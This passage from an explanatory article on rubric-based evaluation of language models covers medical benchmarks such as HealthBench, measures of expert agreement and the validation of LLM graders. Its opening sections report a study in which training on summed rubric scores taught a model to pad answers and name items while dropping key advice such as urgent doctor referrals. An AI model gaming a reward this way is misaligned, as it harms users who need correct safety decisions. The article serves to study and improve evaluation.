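They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of checklist the model trained on and the kind of score developers usually publish. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.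 A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all the grading for both measures. On HealthBench's own collection of physician verdicts, it matched physicians almost as well as they matched each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did clearly worse on complex responses.

Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

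On one test prompt, "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. The first is that a referral must not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second is that the reply must ask for the missing facts that determine whether the case is an emergency, or cover the likely scenarios. The ProRubric version replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

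The researchers' explanation is that the sum pays a fixed price per criterion, whatever the criterion costs the model. A reminder to drink fluids comes almost free, while a correct decision about urgency takes reasoning that a small model often gets wrong. They tested this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

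| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | -0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | -0.9 | -0.8 | -2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When verdicts are summed, an answer scores higher if it drops its key advice and mentions one more item. This comparison is the most useful part of the study for rubric designers because it needs no training run. It also shows a weakness in the remedy, ProRubric, which deducts only 2.2 points when the key advice is missing.

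Other explanations for the fall are possible, so the researchers changed one thing at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria word for word, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
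| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped. Tripling the critical weights didn't help either, perhaps because only 13.5% of the criteria were tagged critical and the rest could still outweigh them. A penalty for drifting away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. A version trained to imitate good answers from the same collection reached 66.3 on appropriateness and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage, so the questions weren't the problem. That result was better than those from every reward in the table, but the model lost 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical exam.

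The fall was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a grader from the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards. GPT-5.6-luna scored the plain grouping slightly above ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3), so the evidence for changing the sum is stronger than the evidence for ProRubric in particular.

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points. Its answers still average 9,800 characters, because extra material in one group can offset a failure in another. The evidence also doesn't show that the criteria within a group must be scored all-or-nothing, since a variant that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3.

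Results differed outside medicine. The researchers compared fields on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and leaves out padding. On these, training with the summed score lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the sum in all four fields. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little of the lost appropriateness, so the wording mattered too. The science rubrics also had only 7.5 criteria per question, against 27 to 32 in the other fields, so the effect of the field can't be separated from that of the rubric.

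Results were also mixed when two graders compared whole answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed about science. When users want breadth, as in a survey of research methods, ProRubric's answers sometimes leave out niche items that a summed score would have rewarded.

### One verdict on the whole list

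The simplest alternative to the sum is to give the grader the whole rubric and ask for a single mark. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods in training. For the sum, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so four optional criteria could outweigh an essential one. For the single mark, the grader read the same criteria with their labels and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The single mark gave the best results overall, and they call fixed weights potentially brittle. In the medical experiment above, the single mark matched ProRubric without regrouping or rewriting.

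If the criterion about the doctor is marked "essential", a grader can give Answer 1 a 2 out of 10, however good the feeding advice is. But the criterion has no written weight, and, like any holistic score, the mark doesn't show which fault lowered it. A reasonable compromise is to train on the single mark and keep the separate verdicts for diagnosis.

### Adjusting for length

A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI therefore began adjusting its HealthBench scores for length in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, estimated how many points extra length tends to bring, and subtracts that amount:

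$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters and $c$ is the estimated gain per character. For every 500 characters, $c$ is 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score of the five models in the system card, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. After adjustment it had the lowest, 50.9. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing whether they are adjusted. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), for instance, states that its model leads the comparison on HealthBench Hard, but that comparison uses unadjusted scores.

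There is no standard baseline for length adjustment. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measures length against the median answer for each type of task instead of a fixed 2,000 characters. It also applies a separate safety gate to every item, which the length adjustment does not remove.

Developers can also optimize for the adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose builders told it to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters because of this penalty, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. They also told it never to drop doses, thresholds or warning signs. The penalty is meant to encourage roughly this kind of answer, but the builders chose what to keep partly because it earns rubric points.

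Length adjustment would have revealed the problem with the model trained on the sum. At 11,700 characters, the HealthBench rate deducts about 58 points, more than the model's whole score, though OpenAI estimated that rate on much shorter answers. But length adjustment wouldn't have fixed the problem, since forcing the model to write less left appropriateness almost unchanged. For example, Answer 1 could be cut to three sentences and still not mention the doctor.

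### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

The weights so far express an expert's view of importance. Item response theory, which exam designers use to analyse test questions, estimates weights from the verdicts themselves. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$ is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the underlying quality, $b_i$ is the criterion's difficulty (the quality at which half of answers meet it) and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The information a verdict carries about quality is $a_i^2 P_i(1-P_i)$. With $a_i = 1$, a criterion that half of answers meet carries 0.25, while one that 95% meet carries about 0.05.

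*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) weights criteria in proportion to this information, averaged over the range of quality in the systems tested, and also uses it to choose which criteria to keep. On one set of financial tasks, 49 well-chosen criteria reproduced the reference ranking of 15 systems to the target accuracy, while a random selection needed 131. The evidence that criteria differ in how well they discriminate is weaker. In five of the six datasets, two standard statistical tests favoured a simpler model in which every criterion discriminates equally well.

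A criterion can be important without being informative. If all the systems under test recommend taking the baby to a doctor, criterion A doesn't distinguish them, and this method gives it no weight. The next system could then leave out the doctor without losing points. Chen, Sun and colleagues do use a separate rule with penalties for high-risk tasks, and a medical rubric needs something similar. Information weights are useful for ranking systems efficiently, but they can't define what a safe answer must contain.

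*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model to set the reward in training. The method finds the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts instead of adding points, so two answers with equal totals can earn different rewards. Compared with the weighted sum, it raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points with one small model and made almost no difference with two others. Answers were shorter in every comparison, which is encouraging, but the main measure was still the share of criteria met, which can rise while answers get worse. The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality. Answer 1 is thorough but not urgent and Answer 2 is the reverse, so no single quality describes them both.

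## How far experts agree, and what their disagreement means

Two experts may judge the same reply differently, and a weighted sum of one expert's verdicts doesn't show this. One paediatrician might accept "ring the surgery when it opens" as telling the parent to have a doctor see the baby today, while another might object that it doesn't specify the day. Criterion A accounts for 5 of the 13 points in the fever rubric, so this disagreement changes the score by 0.38. Teams therefore have two or more experts grade the same outputs and publish a measure of their agreement. These measures are hard to compare because teams calculate them in at least five ways.

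### Five ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which two experts match. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would have happened by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Teams use it when two experts sort the same items into categories, such as met and not met:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the experts always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. With more than two experts, teams often average kappa over all pairs.

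Krippendorff's alpha works for panels of any size, even if experts skipped some outputs. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the marks were shuffled among the outputs. On a graded scale, the analyst can give large gaps more weight. With squared differences, a gap between 2 and 8 counts 36 times as much as a gap between 4 and 5. Researchers commonly treat data with an alpha below 0.67 as too unreliable to support conclusions. A negative alpha means that experts disagree about the same output more than they would if their marks were shuffled.

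The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for marks on a scale. It estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between outputs and not from the graders. If $r$ is the ICC for one grader, the ICC for the average of $k$ graders is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The average of several experts' marks can be much more reliable than one expert's marks. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96.

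Macro-F1 comes from machine learning, and teams use it for yes-or-no verdicts when one answer is much more common than the other. The F1 for a category is twice the number of items both experts placed in it, divided by the number the first expert placed in it plus the number the second expert did. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer category counts as much as the common one. It isn't corrected for chance agreement, so two experts who tossed coins would score about 0.5.

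### Why 90% agreement can mean 0.44 or 0.80

If two experts agree on 90 of 100 verdicts, how much that agreement means depends on how often they mark criteria as met.

| | Each marks 90 as met | Each marks 50 as met |
|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 85 | 45 |
| Both say not met | 5 | 45 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
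| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Two people who each marked a random 90% of criteria as met would both say "met" on 81% of them and "not met" on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. The experts agreed on 90%, which is 8 of the 18 points available above chance, or 0.44. If verdicts were evenly split between "met" and "not met", chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 90% would be 40 of the 50 available points, or 0.80.

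The 0.44 reflects a real difference in reliability, because the experts who mark 90 as met agree less often on which replies fail. Each of them finds ten failures, but only five are the same, so when one says that a reply leaves out the doctor, the other agrees half the time. The experts with the even split share 45 of their 50 failures. Another index, PABAK, equals $2p_o - 1$. It is 0.80 for both pairs, so it does not show this difference.

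Published agreement figures can change order when kappa is used to correct for chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians judged short answers from five models on the MedQADE test. They agreed on 89.1% of verdicts for a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% for the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the small model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians would often have agreed by chance that an answer was wrong.

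Kappa is a poor measure of agreement when marks are very lopsided. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators rate machine-written summaries of legal issues, and most items got the same high mark. The paper calls kappa unstable in that situation and relies on another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, which never fell below 0.93. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student essays, warns that disagreement over a few rarely used marks can likewise lower alpha.

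Kappa will therefore tend to fall as models improve and meet most criteria, even if the experts grade as carefully as before. Anyone who publishes a kappa should publish the share of "met" verdicts next to it.

### Agreement in medicine, law and finance

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the physician verdicts that OpenAI collected for the original HealthBench. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues had two separate groups of Chinese physicians grade the same replies against 30 criteria per case. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers to 101 law and finance tasks. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys graded 341 rubric items from answers to legal research questions.

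| Test | Field | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | Cases without a dispute | 77.5% |
| | | Macro-F1, by theme | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| ClinConsensus | Medicine | Macro-F1, by model graded | 0.71 to 0.84, mean 0.77 |
| MedQADE | Medicine | Raw agreement | 84.1% |
| | | Mean kappa over pairs | 0.61 |
| | | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 |
| PRBench | Law, finance | Kappa | 0.59 |
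| | | Macro-F1 | 0.81 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | Law | Agreement with the majority | 83.4% |
| | | Kappa | 0.64 |

HealthBench and ClinConsensus have similar raw agreement, but by the formula above, kappa would be roughly 0.38 for HealthBench and 0.54 for ClinConsensus. Pairs of physicians matched on about 78% of HealthBench verdicts. In ClinConsensus, the mean macro-F1 of 0.77 must be close to the raw agreement, because the two groups marked 51% and 54% of criteria as met, a nearly even split. Kappa is lower for HealthBench because 77% of its verdicts were "met", so more matches would be expected by chance.

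PRBench reports 93.9% agreement on whether its criteria were valid and a kappa of 0.59 on whether answers met them. These figures are compatible because experts can agree that an answer should explain the tax risk and still disagree about whether two sentences on it are enough.

The MedQADE figures exclude abstentions, so they describe agreement among physicians who felt able to judge. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The physicians also saw a reference answer when judging. When they rated question difficulty, with no reference to compare against, alpha was only 0.21.

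An expert usually agrees more with the majority of a panel than with one colleague. In MedQADE, kappa averaged 0.61 between two physicians but 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. This matters when developers compare a machine grader with people, because they often score the machine against a majority and the people against each other. It isn't always clear which comparison a figure describes. The text of *Legal Research Bench* gives 0.64 as attorneys' agreement with the majority label, while Nagl lists it as agreement between attorneys.

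### Where disagreement in HealthBench comes from

HealthBench has enough physician verdicts to look for causes of disagreement. In it, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply in one conversation. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 for met and 0 for not met, then estimated how much of the variation each source explains. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since replies meet some criteria much more often than others. The physician accounted for 2.4%, since some physicians are stricter than others. The case accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

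That last figure, 81.8%, combines unexplained disagreement with real differences between replies, some of which meet a criterion while others don't, because the analysis had no separate term for the reply. By a rough calculation from how often pairs of physicians disagree, about 58 of those points come from physicians disagreeing about the same case and about 23 from real differences between cases. The 58 points are still far more than the 2.4 from leniency.

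A separate analysis avoids this problem by using disagreement itself as the outcome. Which criterion physicians were grading explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disputes by just 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion predicted disputes only slightly better than chance.

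Missing information was one of the few things that did matter. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some HealthBench questions by type of uncertainty, which gave 8,526 cases to compare:

| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

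The odds of a dispute (the disputed share divided by the undisputed share) were 0.39 with missing context and 0.15 with no uncertainty, so missing context raised the odds by a factor of about 2.5. Real medical uncertainty did not change them.

Doctors may disagree less when medicine has no settled answer than when a question leaves out details. Two doctors who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good reply should admit it. But if a parent writes only "my baby has a fever", one physician may picture a six-week-old and another a healthy toddler. They will then disagree about whether "see how she is tomorrow" is safe, even though they would give the same advice if they knew which child it was.

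The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. Nobody took a complete question, removed the baby's age and had physicians grade it again. Vague questions may also have criteria that are harder to judge. And the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes, so most of it has some other source.

Some of the disagreement may arise because individual experts are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded a case twice, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether a grade reflects a physician's settled view or a passing one. Most cases also had only two graders, so a typical dispute is a one-to-one tie.

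Graders disagree over vague replies as well as vague questions. In ClinConsensus, agreement was lowest for replies that sounded reasonable but left emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans implicit. Graders differ on whether to give credit for what a reply only implies. For the three models with the best agreement, about 6% of cases fell below a macro-F1 of 0.6, compared with about 28% for the two models with the worst.

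### When experts apply different standards

Experts sometimes disagree for reasons other than missing facts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 essay answers out of 10, all using the official grading regulation and a model answer. Overall agreement was poor (alpha = 0.36), but nearly all the disagreement came from one question, where alpha was -0.34. On the other two questions, alpha was 0.75.

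The question concerned a company director who exceeded his authority. Three candidates reached the right result but didn't cite the decisive section of the code, which protects people who deal with the company in good faith. One examiner considered such reasoning unusable and gave marks of 1, 1 and 2, while the other two considered it good and gave marks between 6 and 8. All three examiners had noticed the omission, but the regulation doesn't cover this case. With 15 answers the figures are imprecise, but the pattern in the marks is clear, and the Bar Council needs to write a rule for correct answers that omit the decisive section.

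Three psychiatrists disagreed more widely in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After a 90-minute calibration session, they rated 360 AI replies about mental health on eight five-point scales. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. It was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", on which one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that a second psychiatrist gave a 4 on this scale, the first gave 163 a 2.

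Interviews explained the gap. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and neither psychiatrist was careless.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is a conflict of values that better measurement can't remove. They are right about the conflict, but the scale exaggerated it. "Boundaries" combines two checkable requirements: reminding the user that they are talking to an AI and suggesting professional help. With a separate criterion for each, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on most verdicts. They would still have disagreed about how many points the reminder deserves, but a team can discuss that weighting openly.

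The low ICCs also partly reflect a lack of variation in the marks. If a rater gives nearly every reply the same mark, other raters have little variation to match. Raters disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which is worrying, but the difference from other topics was small. Marks for replies about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

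### What to do with a disagreement

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If a criterion is vague or a rule is missing, the team should rewrite the criterion or add the rule. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which correctors' marks for the same script spread over 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), splitting each answer into separate points before grading raised lawyers' agreement on correctness by 11%. Rewriting will probably help less with HealthBench's shared criteria, because which criterion is being graded explains little of the disagreement there.

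If experts disagree because they are imagining different patients, the team can add the missing facts to the question. If this reduced disputes over HealthBench's vague questions to the rate for clear ones, about a third of the disputes in the tagged cases would disappear. But real parents do leave out their baby's age, and a test that always supplies it can't show whether a model would ask for it. For such questions, the team can leave the prompt unchanged and rewrite the criterion: "asks the baby's age, or says what to do if she is under three months."

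Disagreements that remain can go to an adjudicator. In MedQADE, two physicians graded most answers, and a tenth physician graded the questions that still had an unresolved answer. The tenth physician's votes settled 2,537 of the 2,770 unresolved verdicts, but about one label in seven in that part of the test now depends on that one person's vote. If an adjudicator also writes down the reason for a decision, later graders have a rule to follow.

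Majority votes and averages work well when experts make independent mistakes, as the 17 law professors show, but badly when experts split between two consistent views. One of the disputed Thai answers received marks of 1, 7 and 8. The average is 5.3, which falls in the regulation's band for "acceptable" reasoning, although none of the three examiners chose that band. A majority vote would produce a mark that two examiners could defend, but it would hide that the third would have failed the candidate.

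Teams can also remove annotators who disagree with the rest, which raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. Without the strict examiner, alpha for the Thai panel rises from 0.36 to 0.76. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), where legal experts judged whether AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act, removing some annotators raised alpha from 0.65 to 0.79. To justify removing an annotator, a team needs separate evidence that the annotator was wrong, such as poor results on outputs with known faults.

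A gentler version gives more weight to experts who seem more accurate. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, and it doesn't require an answer key. It starts from the majority verdicts and estimates how often each expert wrongly says "met" or wrongly says "not met". It then recalculates the probable verdict on every item, giving more weight to the reliable experts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that "met" and "not met" are equally likely beforehand. If the first says "not met" and the others say "met", the probability of getting these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the correct answer is "not met" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is "met". The method therefore overrules the majority and puts the probability of "not met" at 80%.

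The method assumes that every item has one true verdict and that experts err independently. Neither assumption holds for the Thai question. The method would give the strict examiner less weight for being outvoted, even if their reading of the law is better. It also needs many overlapping verdicts, and a set like HealthBench's, with two graders for most cases, provides few.

The last option is to keep the disagreement in the data. If two of three experts mark a criterion as met, the team can record 2/3 instead of 1. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that an evaluation can then distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians support. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from the full range of expert views. Recording the disagreement is honest, and for evaluation it requires almost nothing beyond the extra verdicts. But the developer still has to decide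 what the model should do, because a chatbot has to send a suicidal user one reply, which either includes the reminder that it is an AI or leaves it out.

### Agreement without validity

All these methods aim at reliability, meaning that another expert would give the same verdict. High agreement doesn't prove validity, which means that the verdict measures what it should. According to Nagl, studies have found that law graders give higher marks to longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If every grader on a panel likes jargon, their marks will agree closely, partly because they are rewarding vocabulary instead of legal skill. Adding more graders with the same taste makes the average more stable but doesn't make it more valid.

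A rubric can create the same problem. Suppose the team can't agree on how to apply criterion A and replaces it with "contains the word 'doctor'". Experts would then agree almost perfectly, but a reply that says "no need to bother the doctor tonight" would pass. Coarser scales also raise agreement, and Nagl notes that they do so partly by discarding information. A team that keeps only the criteria experts agree on will therefore tend to lose the ones that require judgement.

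Even when experts agree closely, their rubric may be incomplete. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), two groups of Korean lawyers graded models' predictions of court decisions. The rubrics listed the issues that the court had addressed and its conclusion on each. The lawyers' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.87, well above the usual threshold. This shows that they could consistently check whether an answer matched the judgment, but not that the judgment contained every issue worth raising. If a model noticed an argument that both parties had missed, the lawyers would agree in giving it no credit for that.

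Testing a rubric's validity requires evidence from outside the panel. Yang and colleagues checked whether lawyers' marks put their three quality levels in the intended order. The rubric scores barely did. A smaller test is to delete the key advice from a good reply, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and grade it again. If the score hardly falls, the rubric is invalid for this purpose, even if its graders agree closely.

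## Language models as graders of expert criteria

A language model can grade far more replies than a panel of experts can, but it can misread a reply or favour a certain style, so developers have to compare its grades with experts' grades before they rely on it.

### Inside a grading call

To grade Answer 1 on criterion A, the software sends the machine grader a prompt containing the answer, the criterion ("tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today") and an instruction to reply yes or no. The grader should reply no, because Answer 1 never mentions a doctor. The software then repeats this for each of the other four criteria.

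Wang and colleagues grade ProfBench responses in nearly this way. They leave the original task out of the prompt because the experts wrote each criterion to make sense without it. Other criteria need more context. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested second opinions on difficult hospital cases, and one criterion was whether an opinion invented facts about the patient. The grader therefore received the case as well as the opinion, along with a definition of the criterion and a description of each mark from 0 to 3. It returned a written reason and a mark, or stated that it could not evaluate the opinion. The software never recorded a technical failure as a zero.

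A language model can become a much less reliable grader without context and human oversight. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a study of school essays on scientific evidence, GPT-4o agreed with human markers at a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75 when it had a detailed prompt and graded examples. Kappa fell to -0.05 when the researchers removed the context from the prompts and stopped human oversight. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

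Graders can also disagree because of how a criterion is worded. For *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) wrote rubrics for 282 questions that patients and relatives had asked a pancreatic cancer helpline. One draft criterion simply stated that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to improve outcomes in any cancer. One machine grader gave a reply 0 out of 10 because it didn't mention the lack of proof, while another gave the same reply 10 because it didn't support using vitamin C. The revised criterion requires the reply to state the fact explicitly.

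A call to the grading model can cover one criterion or the whole rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and a safety test that experts had already marked. Sending the whole rubric in one call worked best. It cut the average gap between the model's marks and the experts' by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods.

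This may not apply to rubrics like ProfBench's. The RAND graders had to give a whole response a numeric mark, whereas ProfBench's experts had already written separate yes-or-no questions. Dev and colleagues also found that a list of items may help small models or tasks with many criteria. A team can try both methods on outputs that experts have graded to see which works better for its own rubric.

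A grader can give its verdict as a single token or reason first. In ProfBench, reasoning improved the graders that could run with or without it by 0.7 to 4.8 points, but further increases in reasoning effort brought no consistent gain. A written reason also helps an expert diagnose a wrong verdict, but it doesn't prove how the grader reached that verdict. Bokov and colleagues note that models can rationalise a decision after the fact.

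### Validating a grader against experts

To validate a model grader, a team sets aside outputs that nobody used to tune the grader or its prompt. At least two experts grade these outputs independently, and then the model grades them. The team should use the same statistic to measure how closely the experts agree with each other and how closely the model agrees with each expert.

Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-5's grading with that of two oncology fellows on 40 held-out questions with 424 criteria. Wang and colleagues compared dozens of graders with experts' verdicts on reports by three models, then had two more experts in the same field regrade 1,127 of the verdicts. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, rechecked OpenAI's HealthBench grader against 3,000 physician verdicts.

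| Test | Grader | Kappa, grader and experts | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | GPT-OSS-120B | about 0.57 | 0.91 |
| PanCanBench | GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | about 0.41 | about 0.36 |

The approximate kappa values are converted from macro-F1 scores (0.787 for ProfBench's grader, and 0.707 and 0.681 for HealthBench). If two graders mark the same share of criteria as met, kappa equals 2 × macro-F1 − 1.

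As graders, GPT-5 matched experts on PanCanBench, while GPT-OSS-120B fell far short of them on ProfBench. Yet GPT-OSS-120B agreed with ProfBench's experts slightly more than GPT-5 agreed with PanCanBench's. GPT-OSS-120B fell short because ProfBench's experts agreed with one another unusually well. Matching experts is therefore an easy standard to meet where they often disagree.

It also allows for many errors. The kappa and F1 that Zhao and colleagues report imply that GPT-5's verdict differed from a given fellow's on roughly 21% of criteria, or about 90 of the 424. The fellows disagreed with each other on about 20%. If a grader had the same error rate on the fever rubric, and its errors were independent, all five of its verdicts would match an expert's less than a third of the time.

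A machine grader can have the same kappa with a fellow as two fellows have with each other and still make less reasonable mistakes. Two fellows may differ over whether a vague sentence counts as a recommendation, while the grader may have overlooked a sentence that both of them saw. Someone has to read the disagreements to tell which kind they are.

Grading errors affect average scores less than individual verdicts. When Wang and colleagues scored three models with their chosen grader, the totals differed from those based on the experts' verdicts by only 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, because wrong passes and wrong fails largely cancelled out. So a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable at judging whether a particular reply is safe to send to a parent.

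RAND's comparison is less demanding because it measures language model graders against non-experts. In several cases, the best method matched or beat a small pilot group of non-expert graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports replacing those graders, but Dev and colleagues still urge developers to validate against experts in the field.

### Why each criterion needs its own check

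A grader that is right 95% of the time on criteria B to E of the fever rubric and 60% of the time on criterion A would average 88%. That average would look excellent in the table above, even though the grader is wrong 40% of the time on the most important criterion.

A language model's accuracy as a grader can vary by field and by criterion. The grader chosen for ProfBench had a macro-F1 of 0.895 in physics and 0.689 in chemistry. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues that compared five machine graders with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining several graders into a jury helped little.

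Bokov and colleagues tuned their grader separately for each criterion. Six physicians rated opinions on 110 cases, of which 80 were used for tuning and 30 for validation. For each of nine criteria, software searched for the short extra instruction that brought the grader's marks closest to the physicians' on the tuning cases. Errors on one criterion never influenced the instruction for another, so good marks for factual accuracy couldn't offset bad ones for safety.

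A team can check a model's grading on each criterion separately when the same few criteria apply to every case. A criterion written for a single question has too few verdicts to be checked on its own, so the team has to group these criteria by type, for example all those about urgency.

The HealthBench grader has been checked against physicians' verdicts on only the benchmark's 34 shared criteria. Agnoli and colleagues used it on 41,180 criteria, mostly written for single questions, to assess the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. They estimated that the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. They could not have graded that many criteria by hand, and the estimate may well be about right, but it depends on the grader being as accurate on these criteria and texts as on the ones physicians checked.

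### Length, position and a grader's own family

A machine grader that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Researchers can run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Position bias doesn't arise when the grader checks a single answer against a yes-or-no criterion.

Bias toward length is harder to deal with, because longer answers also earn points by meeting more criteria. In ProfBench, setting GPT-5 to write more made its reports 32% longer and raised its score by 1.1 points. Setting it to write less made them 31% shorter and lowered its score by 3.0 points. These figures don't separate the effect of extra content from any bias in the grader. To isolate that bias, a team could pad a reply with sentences that meet no criterion and see whether any verdict changes.

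Graders may also favour text from their own model family. Wang and colleagues tested this with reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. For each model, they calculated how far the share of criteria the grader marked as met exceeded the experts' share, then took the difference between the largest and smallest excess. GPT-4.1 exceeded the experts' figures by 5.5, 4.6 and 5.0 percentage points, a difference of only 0.9 points, so the ranking hardly changed.

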